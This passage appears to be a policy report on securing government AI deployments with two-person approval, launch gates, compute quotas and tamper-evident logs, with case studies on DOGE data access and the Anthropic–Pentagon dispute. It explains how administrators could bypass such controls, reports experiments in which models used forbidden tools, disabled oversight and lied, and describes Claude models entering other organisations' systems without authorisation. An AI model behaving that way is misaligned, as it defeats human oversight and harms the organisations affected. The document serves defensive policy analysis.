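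The instructions are in ordinary English, so they are easier to read than program code, but their effects are harder to predict. A sentence telling the assistant to "be concise about appeal rights" might lead it to leave them out. The agency can run a few hundred standard questions through the assistant before and after the change and show the approver which answers differ. This would catch a clumsy saboteur, but not one who makes the harmful behaviour depend on a phrase that isn't in the test questions.

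Fine-tuning is the hardest act to review because nobody can read the billions of numbers it produces. The approver can check the training examples, the training program and the test results, and the signed record can list their fingerprints. A second team usually cannot confirm the result by repeating the run. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so even an honest repeat often ends with slightly different weights. The agency has to trust the machine that did the training and the people who control it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* therefore recommends limiting who may start or modify a training run.

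### A gate that checks before anything starts

Signatures are useful only if something checks them. Google checks them with an internal system called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that assigns programs to machines in Google's data centres. Before a program starts, the system checks whether a second engineer reviewed the code and whether a trusted build service produced the program from that code. Google built it partly to stop a single engineer from running unreviewed code that could read users' data. Each service has its own policy, which can block a program that fails the checks or only raise an alert. Engineers can bypass the checks in an emergency through a "break-glass" procedure. Google sells a version of this system, called Binary Authorization, to its cloud customers.

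Some work cannot go through code review because an engineer has to act on a running system. For such work, Google uses multi-party authorisation, which requires a colleague to approve a sensitive action beforehand. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), written by Google engineers, points out that a hacker who had taken over several office computers could supply both approvals, and describes a further approval from a separate, better protected device such as a phone. It also describes a wider policy under which engineers change live systems only through automation, tools that check each command, or a recorded emergency route. Google estimated that this policy could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages it had examined. An agency may therefore want these controls even if it doubts its staff will ever turn malicious.

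For an AI system, the gate has to check the fingerprints of the program package, the weights and the instructions. A standard gate checks only the package. But the weights are so large that the program usually loads them from separate storage after it starts, and it may fetch its instructions the same way, so an administrator could swap either one without changing the approved program. Reading a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, which is too long to wait whenever rising demand requires a new instance. Software can instead divide the file into blocks and check each block as it loads.

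The gate should also check that a signed version is current, because old versions keep their valid signatures. Otherwise, an administrator could start last year's configuration, which may lack a filter the agency has since added, without forging anything. The gate should accept only a short list of versions, such as the latest and the one before it, so that the agency can roll back quickly if a patch fails. When the agency adds an important safeguard, it should remove the older version from the list as soon as the new one works.

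### Who can get around the gate?

The easiest way past the gate is to change its policy. In Google's cloud product, anyone who can edit the policy can set it to allow everything. The agency can treat the policy as another signed file that two people must approve, and give permission to edit it to a team that does not run the assistant.

An administrator who controls a server directly can bypass the gate by starting a program on that machine without using the software that checks it. Each server also contains a small management computer that can reinstall the operating system even when the server is off. These computers are part of the management plane, along with the software that distributes work and updates across the data centre. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a compromise of the management plane can spread across a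 whole cluster of machines. The think tank recommends isolating management networks and protecting them as strictly as anything else in the building. It studied data centres that train models, but the servers that run finished models have management planes too.

A stronger design makes the weights useless on a server without a gate. The agency encrypts them and keeps the decryption key in a hardware security module. When a server starts, a chip inside it measures the software as it loads and signs a report of the measurements. The module releases the key only if the report shows that the server is running an approved gate. An administrator could still try to read the decrypted weights from an approved server's memory, which the weight-access controls must address.

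This moves the decisive power from the administrators to whoever can change the module's list of approved reports, so changing that list must require approval from a quorum. The agency must also trust the company that made the chip, and it cannot enforce a two-person rule in that company's factory.

### Quotas for computing power

The gate ensures that every instance is an approved one, but it does not limit how many there are. The tax official who started five hundred copies to read politicians' files would pass every signature check. A quota limits the number of chips the administrators can use, and changing the quota requires dual authorisation.

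Suppose each instance of the pensions assistant needs eight chips. The agency runs ten instances for eight hours a day and two for the other sixteen. Its quota is 100 chips, enough for the busiest hours with a little to spare. Five hundred extra instances would need 4,000 chips, so the quota stops them. But most of the 100 chips are idle at night:

Available: 100 chips × 24 hours = 2,400 chip-hours a day

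Used: (80 × 8) + (16 × 16) = 896 chip-hours a day

The difference is 1,504 chip-hours, enough to run one hidden instance for 188 hours, or nearly eight for a full day. Adding a daily limit of 1,000 chip-hours to the limit on chips would leave 104 chip-hours, enough to run one instance for 13 hours.

If an instance can read 5,000 words a second by handling many documents at once, it could still get through 234 million words in thirteen hours, or a 100,000-word file on each of 2,340 people. A quota can therefore keep an administrator from spying on a whole population, but not on a parliament. Detecting spying on that smaller scale requires records of which files the instances opened and for whom.

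The quota has to cover the whole agency, or an administrator could get a fresh allowance by creating a new project. The approval rule should apply to every increase, however small, except the 24-hour emergency rise. If only doublings needed approval, ten unapproved rises of 10 percent would multiply the quota by 2.6. The approver should see the running total as well as the latest request.

A cloud provider that enforces the quota can also exceed it. The provider's monthly bill gives the agency some independent evidence of how much computing power the agency's administrators used, if the bill goes to the finance office and someone there compares it with the approved amount. But a provider's employee who ran instances for her own purposes would presumably leave them off the bill. To look for such instances, an inspector could compare the provider's records with the servers' electricity use.

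### Logs that administrators cannot alter

An administrator who can edit the logs can hide any of these acts. The simplest protection is to send each record immediately to a machine she does not control, with storage that prevents anyone from changing or deleting it before a set date. RAND includes unchangeable storage, especially for log data, among its baseline controls. Old records can then expire automatically, and only early deletion needs a second approver.

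Each new record contains the fingerprint of the one before it, which makes tampering visible. If somebody deletes record 500, the fingerprint stored in record 501 no longer matches the record before it. A person who controls the whole log could hide the gap by recalculating every later fingerprint. To expose this, the log can send its latest fingerprint every hour to another organisation, perhaps an inspector general. If someone then rewrites older records, the new fingerprints won't match the inspector general's copy, so only records added since the last hourly copy can be changed without detection.

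These controls don't help if the record never reaches the log. One NSA system sent nothing to the agency's central auditing system for about 18 months. An agency can number the records and require a short message every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that silence triggers an alarm. It should also include the logging settings in the signed configuration so that an administrator can't start an instance with logging switched off.

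### When the administrator is an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that can take a series of actions with software tools, such as opening files or running commands. Agencies have reason to let agents administer servers, since much of the work is repetitive and some of it comes up in the middle of the night.

The Pentagon already has many AI agents, though most of them probably do office work. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. Staff can build their own agents on it, and the Pentagon has authorised these agents to work at Impact Level 5, with its most sensitive unclassified data. An agent that summarises such data is only a powerful user. If its owner also connected it to a tool that edits filter settings, it would become an administrator, perhaps without anyone deciding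 that it should.

Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research and the advocacy group AI Policy Network, argue that governments should treat such models as potential insiders. In experiments, models have secretly reached for tools they were not supposed to use, tried to disable their own oversight and lied about what they had done. The memo acknowledges that these controlled tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour and do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic has also reported four real incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

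Existing insider-threat rules mostly define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adapting the rules by testing agents in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and blocking harmful actions. Some practices for human administrators would transfer easily. Just-in-time access suits an agent even better than a person, because software can request a new credential for every task and give it up after a minute. An agency can also record everything an agent types without the intrusion on family privacy that monitoring a person can involve. But an agent has no debts or arrests for continuous vetting to find, and the threat of prison does not deter it.

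All of this depends on knowing which agent did what. If an agent uses its owner's login, its actions will be logged as the owner's, just as an assistant's work at the NSA was logged as a senior executive's. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper that proposed a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents but set no requirements. NIST asked for comments on how agents should prove their identity, how organisations should limit agents' rights, and how to link agents' actions to the people responsible for them.

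### Can an agent be one of the two persons?

An agent can reasonably be the requester. It might detect a full disk, write the command to clear it and ask a human to approve. But if the person who gave the agent its instructions also approves the request, only one human has been involved. The approver therefore has to be someone who neither instructs nor maintains the agent.

Letting an agent be the second approver has more appeal. It would read every line of a long patch, answer at any hour and never get bored. Nobody could bribe it or spend years befriending it. The nurses in the hospital study seldom made independent checks, so an agent might well notice more harmful changes than a tired colleague would.

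However, an insider can practise against an agent. If she can run her own copy of the approving model, she can rewrite a malicious request again and again in private until the copy accepts it, then submit that version. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts 1 percent of disguised requests, and each rewrite has an independent chance. After 300 attempts:

Chance that at least one version passes: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

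With a human approver, every failed attempt would have risked a report to the security office.

The agent also has its own administrators. Anyone who can edit its instructions can tell it to approve requests from a particular account, and that person may be the one it is supposed to check. Using two agents does not solve this. Two instances of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and text that deceives one will probably deceive the other. If each misses 10 percent of harmful changes, the share that both miss could be close to 10 percent, rather than the 1 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from different companies would share fewer weaknesses, provided that different people configure them.

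The argument about coups gives a stronger reason to require two humans. Under a two-person rule, anyone who wants to misuse the system needs another human's cooperation. If an agent can give the second consent, a single administrator or small faction that controls the agent can satisfy the rule without anyone else. NIST's text for dual authorisation calls for two "authorized individuals". It was written in 2020, before agents were administering servers, so an agency would do well to specify that both must be human.

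An agent can still help as an extra checker that may block a request, but its approval does not count towards the two required. It could also explain an unfamiliar command to a human approver, which might have helped Microsoft's digital escorts. The approver should write down her own view before reading the explanation. Otherwise she will tend to repeat the agent's answer, and the check will again be a primed one.

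### What the Pentagon's AI guide recommends

The Defense Department has come closest to recommending dual authorisation specifically for AI systems. Its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers every AI system operated by the department or by a contractor on its behalf. The guide lists security controls for each stage of a system's life. The controls for development include CM-5(4), the NIST enhancement that requires two people to approve changes to chosen parts of a system. The recommendation applies to both the model and the underlying computers.

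For systems in use, the list includes CM-5 only in its basic form, which restricts who may make changes. An administrator who alters a model in service might therefore not need a colleague's consent, even though an engineer who alters the same model during development might. The department does not explain the difference. It may have wanted to let operators fix faults quickly, but a disabled filter causes harm when the system is live. The list for systems in use also includes CM-7(5), which allows only authorised software to run. A launch gate is one way to meet that requirement.

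DoD describes the guide's contents as guidance and best practice, and lets each part of the department choose the controls it considers appropriate and feasible. The guide does not apply to systems already in operation, though the department encourages their owners to adopt it as they update them. Adding a new model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation, but the official responsible for the system can decide that it does. The ordinary baselines for military systems still apply, and they require a formal process for approving changes.

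### NIST's unfinished overlays

Civilian agencies may eventually get similar advice from NIST, which is writing overlays that adapt its catalogue of controls to AI. In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after President Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The planned overlays cover predictive systems, generative models such as chatbots, agents, and AI developers.

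The only detailed draft so far is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. Its candidate controls include least privilege, control of configuration changes and restrictions on who may make them, but none of the dual-authorisation enhancements. NIST described the list as incomplete and invited suggestions. The outline assumes that the organisation has already adopted the baseline for moderate-impact systems, which also omits dual authorisation.

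NIST planned to publish the first full draft for comment by the end of June 2026, but in October the project's page still had only the January outline. NIST plans to publish the volume on agents last and hopes to finish the series in 2027. The overlays will be optional, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they find relevant.

### The defence acts

Congress has given the Pentagon firmer instructions, but they concern policies rather than particular controls. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, became law on 18 December 2025 and gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must include standards for auditing and monitoring those systems to protect them from unauthorised manipulation. The department also had to review its current practices and report to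 the armed services committees by the end of August 2026.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must address insider threats and the theft of AI systems, explicitly including model weights. It will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so it could cover a cloud provider's administrators as well as a laboratory's. The requirements won't bind anyone until the department puts them into its purchasing rules. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says they would also be added to the department's existing programme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. Congress set no deadline for the framework itself, and told the department to weigh its benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

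Neither section mentions dual authorisation. Section 1513 requires the strictest tier to offer protection similar to that of national security systems, but the baselines for those systems leave out the enhancements that would require two people to approve a privileged command or a change to the system. A contractor could meet those baselines and still let one administrator run the command that disables a filter.

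The successor act may favour faster deployment. A non-binding draft for fiscal 2027, proposed by a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, includes sections on a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and on an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". A faster route for new models would make automatic checks at launch more important, since human reviewers would have less time.

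### The White House accord

The newest commitments date from 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, they agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls are supposed to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.

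In December the companies accepted dates for these steps, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of that month they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

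The accord is not legally binding, although President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The published commitments do not mention dual authorisation, and each company will write its own standards. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, though Amazon's cloud hosted the Pentagon's Claude models and Microsoft maintains other Pentagon systems. Rules for their administrators would have to wait for the defence act's framework.

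| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it name dual authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| DoD's AI guide, July 2025 | Nobody strictly: it advises the department and contractors that run AI for it | Yes, for development but not for systems in use |
| NIST's AI overlays, unfinished | Nobody: use is optional | Not among the controls proposed so far |
| Section 1512, December 2025 | The Defense Department | No |
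| Section 1513, December 2025 | The Defense Department now, and its AI contractors once the purchasing rules change | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Not in the published commitments |

The January standards are an early opportunity for the six companies to go further. A company could commit to requiring a second human whenever someone loosens a filter, fine-tunes a model or increases a computing quota, and let its new auditor try to make one of those changes alone.

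## What if the order to bypass the controls comes from above?

Two-person integrity, privileged access management and continuous evaluation all assume that the organisation is loyal but that one or a few of its members may not be. The organisation writes the rules, appoints the approvers and responds to the alarms. If its head wants the rules broken, most of the people who run the controls take orders from the person they would have to stop. This gap is serious because Davidson and colleagues thought heads of state and senior officials were the most likely to plot an AI-enabled coup.

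Suppose the head of the pensions agency wants to know which claimants have given money to an opposition party. The AI assistant could match the agency's files against donation records in an afternoon. But a filter blocks questions about political activity, and nobody can disable it without a second person's approval.

### How each control gives way

The head can simply order both administrators to agree. The one-in-a-million chance of two willing thieves in a pair depended on their deciding independently, and a shared superior takes that independence away. Some administrators would still refuse. Suppose each of the twenty has only a 20 percent chance of obeying an improper order. If software picks a pair at random, both obey 4 percent of the time. But a head who can reassign anyone who refuses needs only two willing people among the twenty:

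Chance that nobody would obey: 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

Chance that exactly one would: 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 5.8%

Chance that at least two would: 100% − 1.2% − 5.8% = 93%

The head would have to ask about ten people, on average, to find two who agree. So the rule probably won't stop the head, but about eight people will have refused and will know what the head wanted, which is useful only if they have someone to tell.

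The best-known two-person rule has the same limit. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must confirm that an order is authentic and turn their keys together, so neither can launch alone. The president alone decides whether a launch is wise, and needs nobody's consent to order one. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers may refuse a plainly illegal order, but the two-person rule exists to prevent unauthorised launches and does nothing to restrain the president.

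Senior officials can bypass privileged access management by granting exceptions. Under NIST's approach, a senior official may accept the risk of running a system without a particular control, and agencies need that flexibility. But it also allows the head of the pensions agency, or someone the head appoints, to sign a waiver that makes a two-hour grant of access permanent. The gateway may still record every session, but the people who review the recordings also work for the head.

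Leaders can use vetting against an administrator who objects. Losing her clearance ends her access and usually her job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals may not review the merits of a clearance decision, and judges have mostly stayed out of such decisions too. Federal law forbids withdrawing a clearance to punish a whistleblower, but the motive is hard to prove. A leader can also waive vetting for newcomers. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump ordered immediate interim Top Secret clearances, lasting up to six months, for White House staff on a list from his counsel. He cited a backlog of investigations.

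### DOGE at the Treasury and Social Security

On the same day, Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose public face was Elon Musk, and told agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified systems. These systems were mostly databases rather than AI models, but DOGE's staff wanted administrator access, and career officials resisted.

Officials at the Social Security Administration, which holds bank details, medical histories and tax information on nearly everyone in the country, resisted giving DOGE staff access to its records but quickly lost. *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, says DOGE staff sought "unprecedented" access, including to records that identified people. After a standoff,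 career officials resigned and a new acting head granted the access. Press reports identified him as Leland Dudek, a mid-level official whom the agency had earlier put on leave over his dealings with DOGE. An earlier opinion from the same court, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025), described the access as exceeding that of "all but the few most experienced and trusted" employees.

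The Treasury's most senior career official, David Lebryk, left at the end of January 2025 after resisting DOGE's requests for access to the federal payment system, according to press reports. The department kept some technical controls in place, which didn't keep out a DOGE engineer, Marko Elez, but limited what he could do and left evidence of what he did. According to the department's court filings, staff gave Elez a monitored laptop and took him through one payment system in a supervised session. They also mistakenly gave him the right to change records in that system, but noticed and corrected the error the next day. The logs indicated that he had not used that right. A later forensic review found that he had emailed a spreadsheet of personal details to two officials at another agency, unencrypted and without the approval that Treasury policy required.

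The Social Security Administration knew much less about what its own DOGE team was doing. In early 2025, government lawyers told the trial court that DOGE "has not received any data from SSA", according to the *Motion for Discovery* (2026) by Democracy Forward, which represents the unions and retirees who sued. In January 2026, the government filed a notice correcting this and other statements. Three weeks before the judge first restricted access, a member of the team had copied a senior DOGE adviser on an email with a file that the agency believed contained Social Security data.

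The Fourth Circuit called the government's admissions "alarming". The team had shared data through an outside server the agency had not authorised, and the agency could not establish exactly what the team had put on it or whether the data was still there. The government may not have fully obeyed the judge's restrictions. Team members may also have agreed to give data to a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states.

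These are the government's admissions, several of them tentative, and no court has yet tested them at trial. According to a passage of the notice quoted by the blog emptywheel, the agency found the problems by reviewing records it obtained in or after October 2025. The conduct had taken place the previous spring, when nobody outside the chain of command was reading the records.

### What whistleblowers alleged

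The most serious claims come from insiders and remain in dispute. Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged in August 2025 that DOGE staff had put a copy of records on more than 300 million people in a cloud environment without independent security oversight. The agency replied that it kept the data in a secure environment closed off from the internet and that it knew of no breach. Borges resigned within days, saying the agency had made his position intolerable.

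In April 2025, Daniel Berulis, who worked in IT at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, alleged that controls described in earlier sections had been bypassed there. He said that DOGE engineers had demanded accounts with almost unlimited rights to read, copy and change data, and that his colleagues had been told not to log what those accounts did. He said he then noticed about ten gigabytes of data leaving the network and found monitoring tools switched off. The board denied that DOGE had requested or received access and said its own inquiry had found no breach. If Berulis was right, the missing logs would make his claims difficult to prove.

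In March 2026, The Washington Post reported a third allegation, that a former DOGE member had said he took Social Security data to a new job. The government pointed out that the newspaper had not independently confirmed this. Judge Harvie Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit warned his colleagues against treating an unsubstantiated report as fact before any investigation had finished.

### The case for the president's access

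The administration argued that an elected president is entitled to use his own agencies' systems, because the Constitution gives him the executive power and voters cannot hold him responsible for agencies whose computers his appointees may not open. If career administrators could choose which appointees might log in, unelected officials would have a veto over the government. The Privacy Act lets an agency share records with its own employees who need them for their work, and the government maintained that DOGE's teams were such employees. It also asked how anyone could be harmed when one group of officials read files that thousands of others already read.

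Ellen Hollander, the trial judge in the Social Security case, accepted the goal but objected to the method. The issue, she said, was "how they want to do the work" (Michigan Public, 2025). Her objection also carries some democratic weight, because an elected Congress passed the Privacy Act. The Fourth Circuit answered the question about harm with a hypothetical in which a psychiatrist hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor, who reads it. The patient has been wronged even though the journal never left the building.

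In June 2025, the Supreme Court suspended Hollander's injunction in *SSA v. AFSCME* and allowed the agency to give its DOGE team access "in order for those members to do their work". The short order did not decide whether the access was lawful. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Elena Kagan would have refused the administration's request, and that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected to giving DOGE "unfettered access".

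An appeals panel later struck down an early block on access at the Treasury, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management, Bloomberg Law's *Early Block on DOGE Access to Data Vacated by Appeals Court* reported. In April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit voted nine to six to vacate Hollander's injunction. A different majority of nine agreed that the plaintiffs had the right to sue, but the court decided that they had not shown irreparable harm, partly because a judge could later order officials to destroy any illegally obtained data.

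That reasoning relied on the record in 2025, when the data had supposedly gone to eleven people inside the government. It looks weaker now that the agency cannot account for what went to an outside server, because a judge can order a copy destroyed only if someone knows it exists. It would be weaker still for model weights.

The case then went back to Hollander. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), she allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony. The government replied in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants’ Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court’s April 14 Order* (2026) that the dispute was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. Hollander rejected the motion in June, in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026).

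The clearest ruling on the law concerned the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote in New York held that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act, one on disclosing records to other agencies and one on keeping them secure. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, quotes her finding that the record offered "no support" for the idea that a modernisation agenda had prompted the access. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that took part in the case. The ruling came 21 months after the access began, when many of DOGE's staff had already left the government. The plaintiffs are still asking the court to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE's people may have kept, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE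 access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

### Who could hold the second key?

A second approver whom the agency's head cannot command would solve part of the problem. This person would have few requests to review. At the pensions agency, requests to disable a filter, delete logs early or double the computing quota total eight a year, and the agency could add requests to make new copies of the weights. But every candidate for the job has at least one serious weakness.

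| Second approver | Speed | Secrecy | Understanding of the system | Who can remove the approver | Democratic standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another agency | Hours | Good | Good, if it runs the same model | The president | Answers to the same elected president |
| Inspector general | Hours to days | Good | Varies | The president, after notice to Congress | Appointed by the president, usually with Senate approval |
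| Court | Hours in an emergency, often weeks | Good, if the court is built for it | Poor without technical advisers | Congress, by impeachment | Unelected, but applies laws that Congress passed |
| Congressional body | Days | Harder to keep | Good at the GAO | Congress | Strong, but the Constitution limits its role |
| AI company | Minutes | Good among cleared staff | Best | The government, by ending the contract | None |

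Another agency is the most practical choice. Its administrators may know the same model and already have clearances, and they do not depend on the pensions agency's head for promotion. They could well stop an agency head acting without the president's knowledge. They offer little more protection against a president than the pensions agency's own staff would, because the president can dismiss the heads of both agencies.

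Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to both the agency head and Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email. A federal judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, which requires 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed reason. She did not reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again. Even an inspector general with secure tenure would be an awkward choice to approve a bypass, because the law that created these offices forbids giving them responsibility for running programmes, so that they never have to audit their own decisions.

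Judges are the hardest to remove, and one of them briefly did something close to this job. In February 2025 a judge in New York barred the Treasury's DOGE team from the payment systems until the department showed that its members had proper vetting and training. She admitted one member in April, and in May she let the Treasury admit others on the same conditions without asking her first. Two months is far too slow for a military command, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves wiretaps of suspected foreign agents in secret, has a quicker procedure for emergencies. The attorney general may start the surveillance first, then must apply to the court within seven days.

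That court's record also shows the risk of relying only on the requester's account. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the court's judges had approved. A court that approved changes to AI systems would need its own engineers and access to the logs. It might also defer heavily to the government in wartime. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, describing the harm to the company as "relatively contained", and was reluctant to supervise how the department obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

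Congress has the best democratic claim to check a president, and its auditor, the GAO, is well protected. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. When DOGE asked to assign a team there in May 2025, the GAO refused, saying it belongs to the legislative branch. Being part of that branch probably also prevents the GAO from approving an agency's commands. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions. In 1983, the Court had struck down laws that let a chamber of Congress veto individual executive decisions.

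### The company as second approver

The AI company knows the system best and can answer within minutes, and Anthropic came close to proposing itself for this role. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, described a December 2025 meeting in a declaration that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibited uses. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

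Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth regarded this as a veto. He told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. On 27 February Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury removed it within about a week. A company that refuses can therefore make a government change suppliers, but it cannot prevent the use it objects to if a competitor will allow it.

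Joel Thayer, who supported the government in court, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. Anthropic's executives have no more democratic standing than DOGE's engineers had, and probably less. The strongest reply is that an elected government can agree to a supplier's limits on use, by contract or by statute, and can end them openly.

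Courts have disagreed about whether Anthropic's power makes it a security risk. The Pentagon used two laws to exclude the company, and each went to a different court. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California threw out the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts and does not apply to a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

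Lin's ruling also describes a failure of separation of duties. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it himself while negotiating the contract. He explained that reorganisations had moved the task to his office, but nobody had amended the regulation.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

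Anthropic had argued that the law requires bad intent. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. It based the risk on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would be a risk if it were willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

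Henderson's description would fit any company that held a second key, since the key is meant to let the company refuse. OpenAI runs the filters on its own classified deployment, so it arguably has more of this power than Anthropic did. The law permits but does not require an agency to exclude such a supplier, so a department that wanted an outside approver could still have one. However, a later secretary would have a ready legal argument for removing that approver. Congress could prevent this by writing the company's role into a statute.

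The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

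### Measures that inform without a veto

Since every outside approver is slow, removable or legally doubtful, Congress might settle for making sure that someone outside the agency finds out about an order to bypass the controls. This avoids most of the argument about legitimacy. The head of the pensions agency could still give any lawful order, but could not keep it secret from the people whose job is to check.

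The least intrusive measure is to send the agency log's hourly fingerprint, which exposes later tampering, to a body outside the executive branch, such as the GAO. A fingerprint reveals nothing about what officials asked the AI system, so it raises few concerns about secrecy. Receiving one is not an executive function, so *Bowsher* should not be an obstacle. If the agency head ordered administrators to stop logging, the fingerprints would stop arriving or stop changing. The GAO would then know to start asking questions, but to find out what had happened it would need a legal right to read the log itself, and cleared staff for classified systems.

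Overseers would learn more if software automatically alerted the relevant committees of Congress whenever someone disabled a filter, copied the weights or replaced an approver. Alerts about replaced approvers matter most here, because a superior gets around a refusal by reassigning people. Presidents already have to notify the intelligence committees of covert operations, but that notice depends on a person to send it. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and instructed the CIA not to tell Congress, which learned of them from the press in November. An automatic alert is harder to withhold, although the head could order an administrator to disable it. The committees may also ignore alerts when the president's party controls them, so the minority's senior member should receive them too.

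A statutory duty gives the administrator a reason to refuse that does not depend on her own courage or opinions. American tax law is a good model. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to audit a particular taxpayer. An employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general, and anyone who breaks either rule faces up to five years in prison. Congress could pass a similar law for orders to switch off an AI system's logs or make an unrecorded copy of its weights. An administrator who received such an order could then answer that obeying it would be a crime. However, the threat of prosecution is weakest when the order comes from the president, who oversees federal prosecutors and can pardon subordinates for federal crimes.

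Whistleblower protection has the most obvious gaps. Since 2017 the law has protected civil servants who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation, but it excludes the main intelligence agencies, whose staff rely on separate and generally weaker rules. The officials who enforce the protection are also vulnerable to dismissal. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers, and a member of the board that hears their appeals. The board then went for months without enough members to decide cases.

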